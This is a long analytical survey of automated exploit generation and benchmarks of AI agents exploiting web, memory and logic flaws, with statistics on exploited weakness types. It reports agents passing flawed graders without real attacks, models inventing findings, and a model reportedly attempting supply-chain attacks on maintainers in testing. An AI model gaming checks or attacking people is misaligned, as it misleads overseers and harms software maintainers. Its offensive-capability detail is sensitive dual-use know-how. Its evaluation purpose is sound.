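Researchers first automated exploitation with mathematical tools. A 2011 system by Avgerinos and colleagues used *symbolic execution*, which runs a program with unknowns in place of its input and records the conditions the input must meet to follow each path. When a path reached a memory error, the system added the conditions for a successful attack, such as the return address pointing to the attacker's code. A *solver*, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, then searched for an input that met all of them.

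The system produced 16 working exploits for 14 open-source programs, including two for previously unreported flaws, in just under two minutes on average. It needed the source code and handled only stack overflows and *format string* flaws, in which a program uses a user's text as a template for printing. Avgerinos and colleagues did not aim to defeat address randomization or non-executable memory. For six of the exploits, a person had to supply part of the input, such as the @ sign in an email address.

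In August 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven machines attacked and repaired software for more than eight hours without human help. DARPA (2016) announced that Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, had won. The contest's software was new to the machines, but it ran on a simplified operating system that accepted only seven kinds of request from programs, while Linux accepts hundreds. *Pandora* (2020), which reused the system for research, notes that it also behaved almost identically from one run to the next. This removed much of the difficulty of making an exploit work reliably.

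Even so, the machines exploited only 20 programs. *Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017) gives the total number of programs as 82 in one place and 87 in another, so the success rate was a little under a quarter. Mayhem then competed against human teams, and DARPA's programme manager said that any finish except last place would be shocking.

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that automated systems could not easily analyze the logic of some applications, but did surprisingly well when people suggested inputs. They built a system that used such suggestions and recruited helpers without security expertise. The system found 56 bugs in 85 programs with the helpers and 36 without them. The helpers contributed an understanding of what each program was for.

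Heelan argues in *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters* that all these systems made a more basic mistake by trying to turn a crashing input into an exploit in one step. A human exploit developer usually treats the crash as a starting point and discards most of the original input after understanding the flaw. Heelan's 2016 review of the field found no system that used primitives, dealt with address leaks, or targeted browsers or kernels.

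Heelan's doctoral project instead divided exploitation into stages and searched for a solution to each by trying large numbers of inputs. Each stage could have its own measure of progress. When shaping memory, for instance, the search could score each attempt by the distance between two blocks that had to be adjacent. The system could also assume that memory was already arranged correctly, check whether an exploit would be possible, and only then work out how to produce that arrangement. A person could solve any stage that the system couldn't, and Heelan expected future tools to allow for human help too. Heelan tested the approach on ten flaws in the PHP and Python interpreters.

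### The arithmetic of chains

An exploit that needs several stages to succeed is also less reliable than its individual stages. If there are seven, from triggering the flaw to escaping the sandbox, and each independently works 80% of the time, the whole exploit works about 21% of the time (0.8⁷).

Now suppose the attacker can tell whether each stage worked and can try it up to three times. A stage then fails only if all three tries fail, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%. All seven stages succeed with probability 0.992⁷, or about 95%. Most of this gain depends on knowing whether each stage worked. An attacker who learns only whether the complete exploit worked, and runs it three times, succeeds about 51% of the time.

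The calculation assumes that the tries are independent, so that one failure does not make another more likely. This is reasonable if failures are due to chance, as when memory happens to fall into the right arrangement four times out of five. The assumption is wrong if the attacker has misunderstood something. Suppose that, at each stage, an agent knows what to do for 80% of flaws and has no workable idea for the rest. Extra tries then do not help, and the chance of completing the chain stays at 21%. The same model may well repeat its mistake if it is run again, but a hint or a different model could prevent that.

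Success at different stages may also be correlated, which can improve the agent's odds of completing the chain. If it fails on the same 20% of flaws at every stage, it completes the chain for the other 80%.

Attackers can retry most easily on their own copy of the software, where a crash only requires a restart and alerts nobody. Heelan makes a similar distinction in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026). An agent can search for an exploit offline and use the result later, but when moving through a live network, one wrong action can get the intruder thrown out for good. Delivering an exploit carries some of the same risk, since the target's memory may not match the practice copy's.

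### Whether exploitation is a search problem

Ptacek argues that hardly any problem suits AI agents better than exploitation. Models have learned from vast amounts of source code and from the published literature on types of flaw and ways to turn a stray write into full control of memory. Much of the remaining work is searching for a known pattern that fits the flaw, an input that reaches it and a route from there to control. A test can show whether the exploit works, so the agent can keep trying without a person to judge each attempt, for as long as somebody pays to run it.

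Ptacek also thinks a shortage of experts has protected a lot of software. Skilled people concentrated on browsers, because browser exploits were valuable, and mostly ignored routers, printers and hospital systems. He thinks cheap agents would end that protection, even for software behind layers of sandboxes, because each layer gives the agent the same kind of problem again. But the agent has to get through every layer, just as it has to complete every step in an exploit chain, so each layer lowers its odds of success unless it can retry that layer and see the result.

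Ptacek's main evidence is a project in which Claude Opus 4.6 produced 500 validated reports of serious flaws. This is strong evidence that the model can find flaws, but weaker evidence that it can carry an exploit through every stage.

The opposing view is that experts contribute mainly by choosing what to search. Dullien's theory gives this some support. Nobody knows in advance how many weird states a program has or what its accidental instructions do, and most inputs lead to a crash. A final test can confirm that a finished exploit works, but an agent can't use it to decide which of several half-finished ideas to keep working on.

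Ptacek consulted experienced researchers. None disputed the general direction of the forecast, though some doubted how far it would go. One, at a large software vendor, expected layered defences to keep exploitation difficult even after flaws became easy to find, and thought people with specialised analysis tools would keep an advantage. Another pointed out that many techniques have never been published, so models may not have learned them.

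In January 2026, Heelan tested part of this disagreement by asking agents using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to exploit a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. Both worked out how to read and change the program's memory at will by studying the source code, debugging, and trial and error. They set their own intermediate goals, which designers had set for earlier systems.

In the hardest task, GPT-5.2 had to write a file despite address randomization, non-executable memory, control-flow protection, a shadow stack and a sandbox. It succeeded by chaining seven function calls. This took just over three hours, and the run cost about $50. Heelan had not seen the method before and could not find it documented, though professionals may already know it.

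This weakens the claim that a person has to direct the search, at least for a small program. The agents relied on known gaps in the defences and did not find new ways to break them. QuickJS also has about a tenth as much code as the engines in Chrome and Firefox, and Heelan did not take success on it as proof that the agents could exploit those engines.

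## Records of which kinds of flaw attackers exploit

Memory corruption takes much more engineering to exploit than injection, but attackers use both. The two classes appear about equally often in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, and memory corruption made up about a third of the zero-days that Google counted in 2025. These records depend on what attackers wanted, what defenders noticed, and how hard each flaw was to exploit.

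### Counts by weakness type

MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2026) ranks the weaknesses behind 182 exploited flaws whose CVE records date from June 2024 to June 2025. Cyble's *CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Surged 20% in 2025* (2026) covers the 245 flaws that CISA added to KEV during 2025, of which 94 dated from 2024 or earlier. The last column of the table gives each weakness's place in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, which ranks weaknesses by how common and severe they are among about 39,000 flaws, exploited or not.

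| Weakness | Exploited flaws published June 2024 to June 2025 (of 182) | Added to KEV in 2025 (of 245) | Rank among all flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system command injection | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| Use after free | 14 | 11 | 7 |
| Out-of-bounds write | 12 | 10 | 5 |
| Missing authentication | 11 | Not listed | 21 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 11 | 14 | 15 |
| Path traversal | 10 | 13 | 6 |
| Code injection | 7 | 6 | 10 |
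| Cross-site scripting | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Heap overflow | 6 | Not listed | 16 |
| SQL injection | 4 | Not listed | 2 |
| Missing authorization | 0 | Not listed | 4 |

In a *use after free*, a program keeps using memory after giving it back. An *out-of-bounds write* writes data outside the memory reserved for it. The gaps are there because Cyble lists only the eight most common weaknesses.

Cross-site scripting ranks first among all flaws but accounts for only seven of the 182 exploited ones. Command injection ranks ninth overall and first among exploited flaws. One likely reason is that command injection can give an attacker control of a machine without any action by a victim.

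The ranking of flaw types changes considerably from year to year. In MITRE's *2024 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses*, out-of-bounds writes came first with 18 flaws, while command injection had 6. MITRE's *CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Methodology* (2026) warns that the ranks are highly sensitive to small changes in the data. Totals for the whole KEV catalogue are steadier and nearly equal. UZCERT, Uzbekistan's computer emergency response team, counts 97 command injection flaws, 96 out-of-bounds writes and 86 use-after-free flaws.

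The 2026 figures are less specific about weakness types. CISA added 75 flaws to KEV in the second quarter, and AhnLab's *Vulnerability Trend Report for Q2 2026* lists "improper input validation" among the leading labels. That label could describe almost any injection or memory flaw. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 newly exploited flaws in VulnCheck's wider catalogue for the first half of the year. A third were in content management systems, which are software for running websites, and many of those were in WordPress plugins.

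### Share, chance and victims

A class's share of exploited flaws differs from the chance that attackers exploit a flaw of that class, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose attackers exploited 30 injection flaws and 30 memory flaws in a year, giving the two classes equal shares. If researchers disclosed 1,000 injection flaws and 3,000 memory flaws that year, attackers were three times as likely to exploit a given injection flaw as a given memory flaw.

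*Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* (Verma, 2026) gives figures for such a calculation. Verma works at Securin, which sells help with deciding which flaws to repair first. By late July, Securin's data covered 40,323 CVE records from 2026. Securin classed 1,654 of them (4.10%) as "weaponized", meaning that a public exploit existed. Injection made up 20.1% of all flaws and 24.3% of weaponized ones, while memory corruption made up 19.0% of all flaws and 9.5% of weaponized ones.

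Bayes' rule turns these shares into chances:

P(weaponized | class) = P(class | weaponized) × P(weaponized) ÷ P(class)

- Injection: 24.3% × 4.10% ÷ 20.1% ≈ 5.0%
- Memory corruption: 9.5% × 4.10% ÷ 19.0% ≈ 2.1%

An injection flaw was therefore about 2.4 times as likely to have a public exploit. The shares in Verma's summary differ somewhat from those in the main text but give almost the same ratio, 2.5. The two percentages are approximate because Verma's shares count weakness labels, and one flaw can have several.

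A public exploit does not show that attackers have used the flaw, however. Only 208 of the 40,323 flaws were on Securin's own list of flaws that attackers had used. Injection exploits are short and quick to write, so researchers would probably publish more of them even if attackers did not prefer injection flaws.

MITRE's independent figures do not show the same gap. Among the weaknesses in MITRE's top 25, the injection types have a total of 40 KEV entries and the memory types have 39. If the two classes were about equally common, as in Verma's data, attackers were about equally likely to exploit a flaw of either class. But Verma's shares are from 2026, and most of MITRE's exploited flaws are at least a year older. Injection was probably the larger class at that time, since cross-site scripting and SQL injection held the top two places in MITRE's general ranking. If so, a memory flaw was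 more likely to be exploited than an injection flaw.

So Verma's ratio is good evidence that people publish exploits for injection flaws more readily, but weak evidence that attackers prefer them. The average also covers large differences within the class, with command injection alone supplying half of the 40 entries.

Neither the share nor the chance gives the number of victims. Cisco Talos, the network equipment maker's research group, found that React2Shell, a flaw in software behind many websites, drew the largest share of attacks in 2025, although attackers used it only in the last three weeks of the year. Flaws from 2017 and 2021 came next. In KEV, React2Shell is just one of 245 entries. Even Talos's figures count attacks, many of which may have failed.

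One or two flaws can also harm many organisations at once. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 extortion campaign in which criminals used one or possibly two zero-days in Oracle's business software, then emailed executives at many companies claiming to have stolen their data. Counting flaws would make this campaign look like a smaller problem than a spyware maker that used three flaws to break into the phones of a few dozen people.

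### Why memory corruption is common among zero-days

Memory safety flaws made up roughly 35% of the 90 zero-days in Google's count for 2025, about 21% of MITRE's exploited flaws, and 9.5% of the flaws with public exploits in Verma's data. The three sources cover different periods and sort flaws differently, but the gaps between these shares are large.

The type of software being attacked partly explains which flaws attackers exploit. Browsers and operating systems are written largely in C and C++, and they seldom insert untrusted input into database queries. An attacker who wants to get into a phone therefore usually has to exploit memory corruption, however much work it takes.

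Phones are also worth the work, since they hold their owners' messages, photographs and records of their movements. For the first time, Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware to high-paying customers, than to traditional state espionage groups. Operating systems, including those on phones, accounted for 39 of the 90 zero-days. Browsers accounted for less than 10%, well down from 2021 and 2022. Google's researchers think browser defences are working, but they also think attackers have become better at hiding.

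Google counts each flaw in an exploit chain separately, which further raises the share of memory flaws, because several chains for phones in 2025 used three or more flaws. If one group breaks into a phone with three memory flaws and another breaks into a company's firewall with one injection flaw, memory corruption makes up 75% of the flaws counted but is used in half of the attacks.

Attackers still avoid the hardest parts of exploitation when they can. Charrier and colleagues examined image files that exploited a memory flaw in a Samsung image library. That one flaw was enough for the attackers to reach all the pictures and videos in the phone's media store. The library had no control-flow protection and no sandbox of its own, and the image format made it easy to arrange memory predictably. Google has not confirmed that attackers used this flaw before Samsung fixed it, but two zero-days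 from 2025 could be exploited under the same conditions.

Forty-three of the zero-days were in products for companies, where attackers often had easier options, such as command injection and deserialization flaws. One exploit that Charrier and colleagues collected combined a login bypass, a deserialization flaw and a failure to check that files came from the manufacturer. It gave full control of a remote-access device without corrupting memory.

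Ransomware groups seem to favour this easier route. Cyble lists 24 flaws added to KEV in 2025 that such groups had used. Going by their names, only four are clearly memory errors, while eleven are login bypasses, path traversals or deserialization flaws. A ransomware group can attack whichever of thousands of companies has a convenient flaw, but a spy who wants one person's phone doesn't have that choice of targets.

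### What the records miss

Records of exploited flaws omit attacks that nobody noticed, and attacks on some classes of flaw are harder to notice than others. Missing authorization ranks fourth among all flaws but has no entries in MITRE's set of exploited ones. Attackers may have little use for these flaws, or, as MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026) suggests, monitoring tools may miss the attacks unless somebody has trained the tools on the particular application. The lack of entries is therefore weak evidence that attackers leave logic flaws alone.

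Attacks are also hard to detect on routers, firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network, most of which cannot run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers. Charrier and colleagues counted 14 zero-days in such devices in 2025 and think the true number was higher.

Each catalogue also reflects its keeper's interests. In an alert about five new entries, CISA (2025) described the danger to the "federal enterprise", meaning the US government's own systems. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against its honeypots. Only 12 of those were in KEV, according to Garrity. VulnCheck's list of the most targeted flaws shows that those missing from KEV included code injection in MetInfo, a website management system, and missing authentication in a developer tool.

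VulnCheck's catalogue includes more flaws in small web products than KEV does. Patchstack and Wordfence, two companies that protect WordPress sites, were the first to report exploitation of 90 of its 495 new entries, while CISA was first for 19. If KEV leaves out many flaws in small web products, it probably understates the share of injection flaws among those exploited, which could explain some of the disagreement between Verma's figures and MITRE's.

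The labels for flaw types add more noise to these records. The most common label in the whole KEV catalogue is improper input validation, with 113 entries, according to UZCERT. Some records contain so little detail that nobody outside the software's maker could choose a better label. People who have the details may still disagree. NIST's *CWE Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/10/2026* (2026) reports that VulnCheck's labels agreed with NIST's 59.5% of the time. For one flaw, VulnCheck had recorded missing authentication and NIST's analysts had recorded SQL injection, which puts the flaw in a different class.

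Many companies also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), run by the security industry body FIRST. For each CVE record, it estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit the flaw within the next 30 days. In *Demystifying AI Exploits*, a guide from Google's Mandiant security consultancy, Czarniak (2026) suggests that companies include this probability in their own risk scores. EPSS is useful for deciding what to repair first, but it adds little independent evidence about which classes of flaw attackers exploit. Its model is trained on attacks that sensors have detected, so it will tend to give low scores to flaws whose abuse the sensors miss. A high score may also be due to the product's popularity or to published exploit code.

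### The different mix of flaws that AI finds

Verma also examined 186 flaws whose finders had publicly credited AI. Memory corruption made up 57.7% of their weakness labels, compared with 19.0% for all flaws in 2026, and injection made up 3.8%, compared with 20.1%. Verma's summary gives different figures for the AI group, 50.1% and 4.2%, but these are also far from the shares for all flaws.

The choice of software explains much of the difference. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source projects. On 2 November it showed details of 95 CVE records, of which 65 were for memory corruption and 6 were for injection. About 14 of the 95 were in web applications and related server software, such as Joomla, Mastodon and Rocket.Chat. Five of these were for injection and none was for memory corruption. Among the other 81, mostly in C and C++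 programs such as LibreOffice and Wireshark, four in five were for memory corruption and only one was for injection.

Early AI searches for flaws concentrated on a few programs. In April 2026, VulnCheck found 40 CVE records credited to Anthropic's researchers and their partners. Of these, 28 were for Firefox and 9 were for wolfSSL, an encryption library written in C. In May, Garrity (2026) reported in *The First CVE Wave* that the number of CVE records for Chrome had risen by 563% in a year, and suspected that AI tools were the main cause.

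Researchers also looked for memory corruption because a crash is easier to confirm than a logic flaw. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues focused on it for this reason in Anthropic's February 2026 search with Claude Opus 4.6, and Czarniak gives the same reason for the surge of AI-found flaws in browsers and operating systems. This explanation is hard to separate from the choice of software, since a team that wants crashes will choose C programs.

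Results from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, count against a third possibility, that models are better at finding memory corruption. Its AI system reported 557 memory and calculation errors, only 4.0% of its findings. These were findings rather than CVE records, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Verma's, but it shows that a search with different targets and methods can produce almost the opposite mix. The security company AISLE has also used AI to find flaws in web applications, including one in a medical records system that showed billing data to staff who weren't allowed to see it.

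The published records may also differ from what the models found, because Anthropic gives priority to the most serious flaws and maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the projects' maintainers, which had led to 230 CVE records.

Verma and Garrity differ on whether attackers are especially likely to exploit flaws found by AI. Verma found that 4 of 185 such flaws (2.2%) were on Securin's list of exploited flaws, compared with 0.5% of all flaws from 2026. In Garrity's larger sample, attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 (1.3%). Garrity concluded that this was no higher than normal, because the overall rate for the half-year was 1.4%.

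That 1.4% is too high for a fair comparison, because it divides all newly exploited flaws, including those published in earlier years, by the number of new CVE records. Garrity also reports that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication. Epoch AI counts about 34,900 new records for the same six months, which gives a rate of about 0.6%. By that measure, attackers exploited AI-found flaws about twice as often as other new flaws, although some of the AI-found flaws had been public for longer than 31 days. The difference may again be due to the choice of software, since AI searches have concentrated on widely used programs that would interest attackers anyway. According to Verma, one AI-found memory flaw in the web server nginx had 37 public exploits within little more than a week.

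As AI tools find more flaws, chances calculated by Bayes' rule will also become harder to interpret. Epoch AI counts 17,223 new CVE records in November 2026, compared with 3,009 a year earlier. If AI tools add thousands of memory flaws that maintainers repair before anyone attacks them, the chance that attackers exploit a given memory flaw will fall, even if exploits are no harder to write.

Garrity had traced 126 published CVE records to Anthropic's search by July, and attackers had exploited one of the flaws they describe. It was an SQL injection flaw in Ghost, a program for running websites, and it let a visitor read the database without logging in.

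## Tests of AI agents on web application flaws

In April 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois reported that GPT-4 could exploit 87% of a small set of known flaws. A year later, several of the same researchers tested agents on 40 serious web flaws, and the best exploited up to 13%. The models had not become worse, so most of the drop must come from how the researchers set up the two tests.

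### GPT-4's 87% and CVE-Bench's 13%

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI agent on 15 reproducible flaws, most of them in websites and a few in other software such as Python packages. The agent had a browser, a terminal, web search and the public description of each flaw. It made five attempts at each flaw, and the researchers judged success by hand. With GPT-4, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) at least once, but only 40% of its individual attempts worked. With the nine other models tested, it exploited none.

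Without the descriptions, GPT-4 correctly identified five of the flaws but exploited only one of them. Fang and colleagues concluded that their agent was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. But GPT-4 failed to exploit four flaws it had identified, so the descriptions probably helped with exploitation too.

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) covers 40 flaws in open-source web applications, all with severity scores of at least 9 out of 10. Agents using GPT-4o had 30 rounds per attempt to achieve any one of eight goals, such as reading a secret database table, logging in as the administrator or making the site unresponsive. A program checked the result. For cross-site scripting flaws, the test included a simulated victim.

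The paper defines the 13% success rate inconsistently. Its introduction gives 13% as the rate with descriptions and five attempts, but its results section gives 13% without descriptions and 25% with them. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the original results as 12.5% with descriptions and 10% without, which agrees with the introduction.

On either reading, the two studies' results differ mainly for agents that had descriptions, where the best-of-five rate is 87% in the 2024 study and either 13% or 25% in CVE-Bench. Without descriptions the rates are close, at 7% and between 10% and 13%. CVE-Bench's limit of 30 rounds may explain part of the gap, since five of the 15 flaws in the 2024 study took GPT-4 more than 30 actions on average, and it exploited three of those five. The CVE-Bench flaws were also more severe on the whole, and an agent had to produce an effect that a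 program could detect. The choice of flaws also matters a great deal in a set of 15, because each flaw changes the rate by nearly seven percentage points.

Much of the agents' success with SQL injection in CVE-Bench came from sqlmap, an older program that finds and exploits these flaws automatically. One team of agents could run sqlmap, and reading from a database made up 68% of that team's successes when it had no descriptions of the flaws. In one attempt, the agents confirmed a flaw with sqlmap, then wrote 12 inputs of their own, all of which failed. They went back to sqlmap and extracted the whole database.

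### What BountyBench shows about finding and exploiting

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) scored agents separately on finding, exploiting and repairing flaws. It used 40 flaws from 25 systems, including web applications and code libraries. Organisations had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485 for each flaw. Agents had the source code throughout. To score on finding, an agent had to write an exploit that worked on the current version and failed on a repaired one. For the exploitation task, it also received the full report of the flaw.

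With up to three attempts, the best scores were 12.5% for finding flaws, 67.5% for exploiting them and 90% for repairing them. The agent with the highest exploitation score, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, exploited 27 of the 40 flaws but found only two by itself. These early-2025 models missed most of the flaws even though they had the source code.

The difficulty of discovery explains only part of the gap between 12.5% and 67.5%. One flaw let a user delete another customer's project because the program never checked who owned it. In the exploitation task, the agent received the project's identification number as well as an explanation of the mistake. When Zhang and colleagues told agents only the type of weakness, the total value of the flaws the agents found rose from $9,700 to $18,705.

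The repair scores depended heavily on the harness. OpenAI's o3 repaired 90% of the flaws when it ran in Codex, the company's own coding tool, and 35% when it ran in the researchers' simpler harness. Switching from the simpler harness to Codex raised o3's exploitation score only from 37.5% to 47.5%, so a harness built for editing code seems to have helped much more with repairs than with exploits.

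### Scores from 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI reported the highest published score on CVE-Bench, 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex without descriptions or source code. Fan and colleagues point out that OpenAI used only 34 of the 40 tasks and the original version of the test, in which an audit had found serious grading errors. The grader counted an SQL injection as successful if a delay command appeared in the database's log, even if the database had never run it. The audit estimated that this could inflate scores by 32.5%. Another task required the website to contact a certain server, but an agent could pass by contacting that server directly.

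If a third of GPT-5.3-Codex's successes were false, its true score would still be about 60%, several times the best result of 2025. Some of the rise may come from the model remembering the 40 flaws from its training data, because they had been public since mid-2024.

In May 2026, Fan and colleagues ran open-weight models on a corrected version. The best, Kimi K2.5, exploited 20% of the flaws without being given descriptions of them and 37.5% with descriptions. A flaw counted as exploited if any of 16 attempts worked. When the agent was allowed to revise its own instructions and working methods after each failure, its scores rose to 37.5% without descriptions and 45% with them, for the same number of attempts.

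Agents did much worse on a test with more hidden flaws. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, June 2026) tested them on 110 flaws in 15 real applications, including WordPress and the online shop software PrestaShop. The agents received only a web address.

| Model and harness | Average of three runs | Exploited in at least one of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 16.1% | 28.2% |
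| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 14.5% | 26.4% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max, Qwen Code | 12.4% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Code | 8.2% | 18.2% |
| GLM-5.1, Claude Code | 8.2% | 15.5% |
| Kimi 2.6, Kimi Code | 3.0% | 8.2% |

GPT-5.5's 16.1% does not mean that OpenAI's models had declined since the older GPT-5.3-Codex, because the two tests had different rules. In CVE-Bench, an agent could succeed through any flaw that achieved one of the goals. One agent broke in through a login form that was easier to attack than the page in the official description. Liu and colleagues gave credit only for a listed flaw at the right address, and their agents had 150 steps to look for up to 16 flaws in one application. The average over the whole test was about 20 steps per flaw.

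Models released since June are probably better. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges in a test on real software and hardware, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular's test isn't limited to the web, so it gives only a rough idea of how much Liu and colleagues' scores would change.

### Success rates by flaw type

The 2024 study covers few enough flaws to sort by type by hand. GPT-4 exploited the one SQL injection flaw and four of the five cross-site scripting flaws, counting one that led to running code. These results are old and cover very few flaws, but the larger tests of 2026 mostly report one success rate for all types together.

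Liu and colleagues' 110 flaws included 19 SQL injections, 14 cases of cross-site scripting, five flaws that let an attacker read files and four command injections. GPT-5.5 exploited 31 flaws across 13 of the 17 types. The test has no separate category for deserialization. Liu and colleagues left out flaws that an outsider could exploit only with knowledge of the private code, and gave a deserialization flaw as their example.

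Most tests would have too few flaws of each type to rank the types, even if every test published its results by type. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) uses 30 web challenges, of which four are path traversal, three are command injection and one is blind SQL injection. If an agent exploited two command injection flaws out of four, its true success rate on that type could plausibly be from 7% to 93%.

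Many challenges also involve several types of flaw. One in *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), an analysis of AI tools for testing security, requires a blind SQL injection followed by a malicious file upload. If an agent fails, a pass-or-fail score doesn't show which step stopped it.

*CTFExplorer* (2026) reports that most of its agents' findings concerned access control or injection. This is a share of the reported findings, not a success rate, and it depends on which flaws were present.

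There is no good evidence yet on whether current agents exploit command injection more reliably than, say, deserialization flaws, because the tests have not measured this. The reasons for expecting a difference still hold.

### Where agents fail on web targets

In Liu and colleagues' test, agents failed mainly because they never reached the vulnerable page. GPT-5.5 exploited 35% of flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. Supplying the vulnerable addresses raised one agent's success rate by almost 22 percentage points. Also supplying the type of flaw brought smaller and less consistent gains. With both hints, GPT-5.5's success rate reached 33.0%.

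Telling agents the type of flaw helped more in BountyBench, probably because agents there could search the source code for that type. An agent that sees only a website has to find the right page and the right input by using the site.

Pages behind a login add to this difficulty. For one task, Liu and colleagues removed a check on file names from WordPress's administration area. The agent had to get into that area and find the affected function before it could try a path traversal. Some other pages appear only after a visitor places an order.

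Long interactions can use up an agent's budget before it attempts an exploit. One of GPT-4's successful attacks on a WordPress plugin took 100 actions, 70 of them just to move around the site. GPT-4 failed completely on another application, whose menus depended on JavaScript, because it tried to use buttons and forms before making them appear.

There is less evidence on filters and hidden responses. *CTFExplorer* describes agents getting past a block-list in a command injection challenge of medium difficulty by passing what they had learned from one agent to the next. Fan and colleagues describe a blind SQL injection challenge that only 4.1% of 1,096 human teams solved in a contest. The hard part was detecting that the site's yes-or-no answers were hidden in an encoded cookie. The researchers' original agent missed this and wasted its budget trying to forge cookies, while a revised version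 detected it and solved the challenge in 18 steps.

Agents are also inconsistent. GPT-5.5 exploited 17 flaws in at least two of its three runs and another 14 in just one. This may not matter to an attacker who can pay for many runs, but a company learns little about its security from a single run that finds no flaws.

Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues (2026) write in *Antiproof* that models invent flaws or pass a check without a real attack, which leaves experts with many false reports to review. Their system accepts a finding only if an exploit gives the attacker a new power over a running copy of the software, such as reading a file or skipping a login. Liu and colleagues used a similar check for SQL injection, in which the agent had to retrieve a random string from the database.

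Strict checks can also miss real successes. GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images, that let an attacker write files outside the intended folder. It earned no points because the flaw was not on the list.

### The missing comparison with memory corruption

These results cannot show how much easier web flaws are for AI agents than memory corruption, because few tests give both to the same model under the same conditions. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* (2026), ExploitBench co-creator David Brumley warned that models would not necessarily do as well or as badly on a web application as they did on Chrome. He stressed that Chrome is a very sophisticated program that experts have audited for years.

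The warning matters more now that Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. Agents in that test are given the source code for Chrome's engine and the fix, so a perfect score is not evidence that a model can find a hidden page on an unfamiliar website.

Some test collections contain both kinds of flaw. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes 95 tasks from the UK AI Security Institute that cover web exploitation, cryptography and several other skills. GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the expert-level tasks and Claude Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%. Yet Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5 on Chrome's engine, so nearly equal averages can hide a large difference in one skill. Fan and colleagues ran models on 192 contest challenges, including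 19 web tasks and 38 that involved exploiting compiled programs, but their main results give a single solve rate for the whole set.

A fair comparison would have to give agents the same information about both classes. One round could supply the description, source code and repair for every flaw, and another could supply none of these. Agents would also need the same number of turns and the same freedom to practise on a private copy. Refusals should be counted separately because they don't measure skill, and they can be frequent: o3 in Codex refused 14.1% of the time in BountyBench.

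The two classes would also need a common definition of success. It would be unfair to count one stolen database entry as a success on the web but require full control of a browser. Shakevsky and colleagues' rule, that an exploit must give the attacker a specific new power, could work for both. For example, testers could require the agent to read the same kind of protected file for both classes.

It is hard to choose which web and memory flaws to compare. If testers picked flaws that took experts equally long to exploit, they would remove much of the difference they wanted to measure. A random sample of flaws that attackers have used would avoid this, but it would have the same biases as the attack records.

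To reliably detect a difference between success rates of 60% and 40%, such a test would need about 100 flaws of each class. Zhu and colleagues spent 5 to 24 hours on each web flaw, setting up the application and reproducing the exploit. At that rate, 200 flaws would take 1,000 to 4,800 hours, though the memory corruption flaws among them would probably take longer.

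## Tests of AI agents on logic flaws and misconfigured systems

In Liu and colleagues' web tests, agents failed mainly because they never reached the vulnerable page. With a logic flaw, an agent can reach the right page, send a request that breaks the application's rules, and still miss the flaw because the reply looks normal.

### 132 logic flaws with the rule withheld

AnonVul, the test that Yang and colleagues built from 132 disclosed logic flaws, gives the most detailed results. Each agent received the address of a running application, a login and an instruction to look for logic flaws, but wasn't told which rule the application failed to enforce. It attempted each flaw once with only the running application and once with read-only access to the source code as well. Each attempt was limited to 20 minutes and $5.

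| Model and harness | Running application only | With source code | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 19.7% | 26.5% | 23.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 15.9% | 21.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 11.4% | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| GLM 5.2, mini-swe-agent | 13.6% | 21.2% | 17.4% |
| Kimi K2.6, mini-swe-agent | 4.5% | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5, mini-swe-agent | 1.5% | 7.6% | 4.5% |

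The six agents exploited 63 of the 132 flaws between them. Source code helped every model, but an agent can find a missing check and still not exploit it. Kimi K2.6 read the code of n8n, a program for automating office tasks, and noticed that the function for stopping a job did not check whose job it was, but it never tried to stop another user's job.

Agents did better when they could guess the rule that an application failed to enforce. Their success rate was 11.7 percentage points higher on access control flaws than on the rest, and 11.9 points lower on workflow flaws. Most applications forbid one customer from reading another's files, but the correct order of steps in a workflow varies by application. No agent exploited any flaw that depended on what a piece of data meant in its context.

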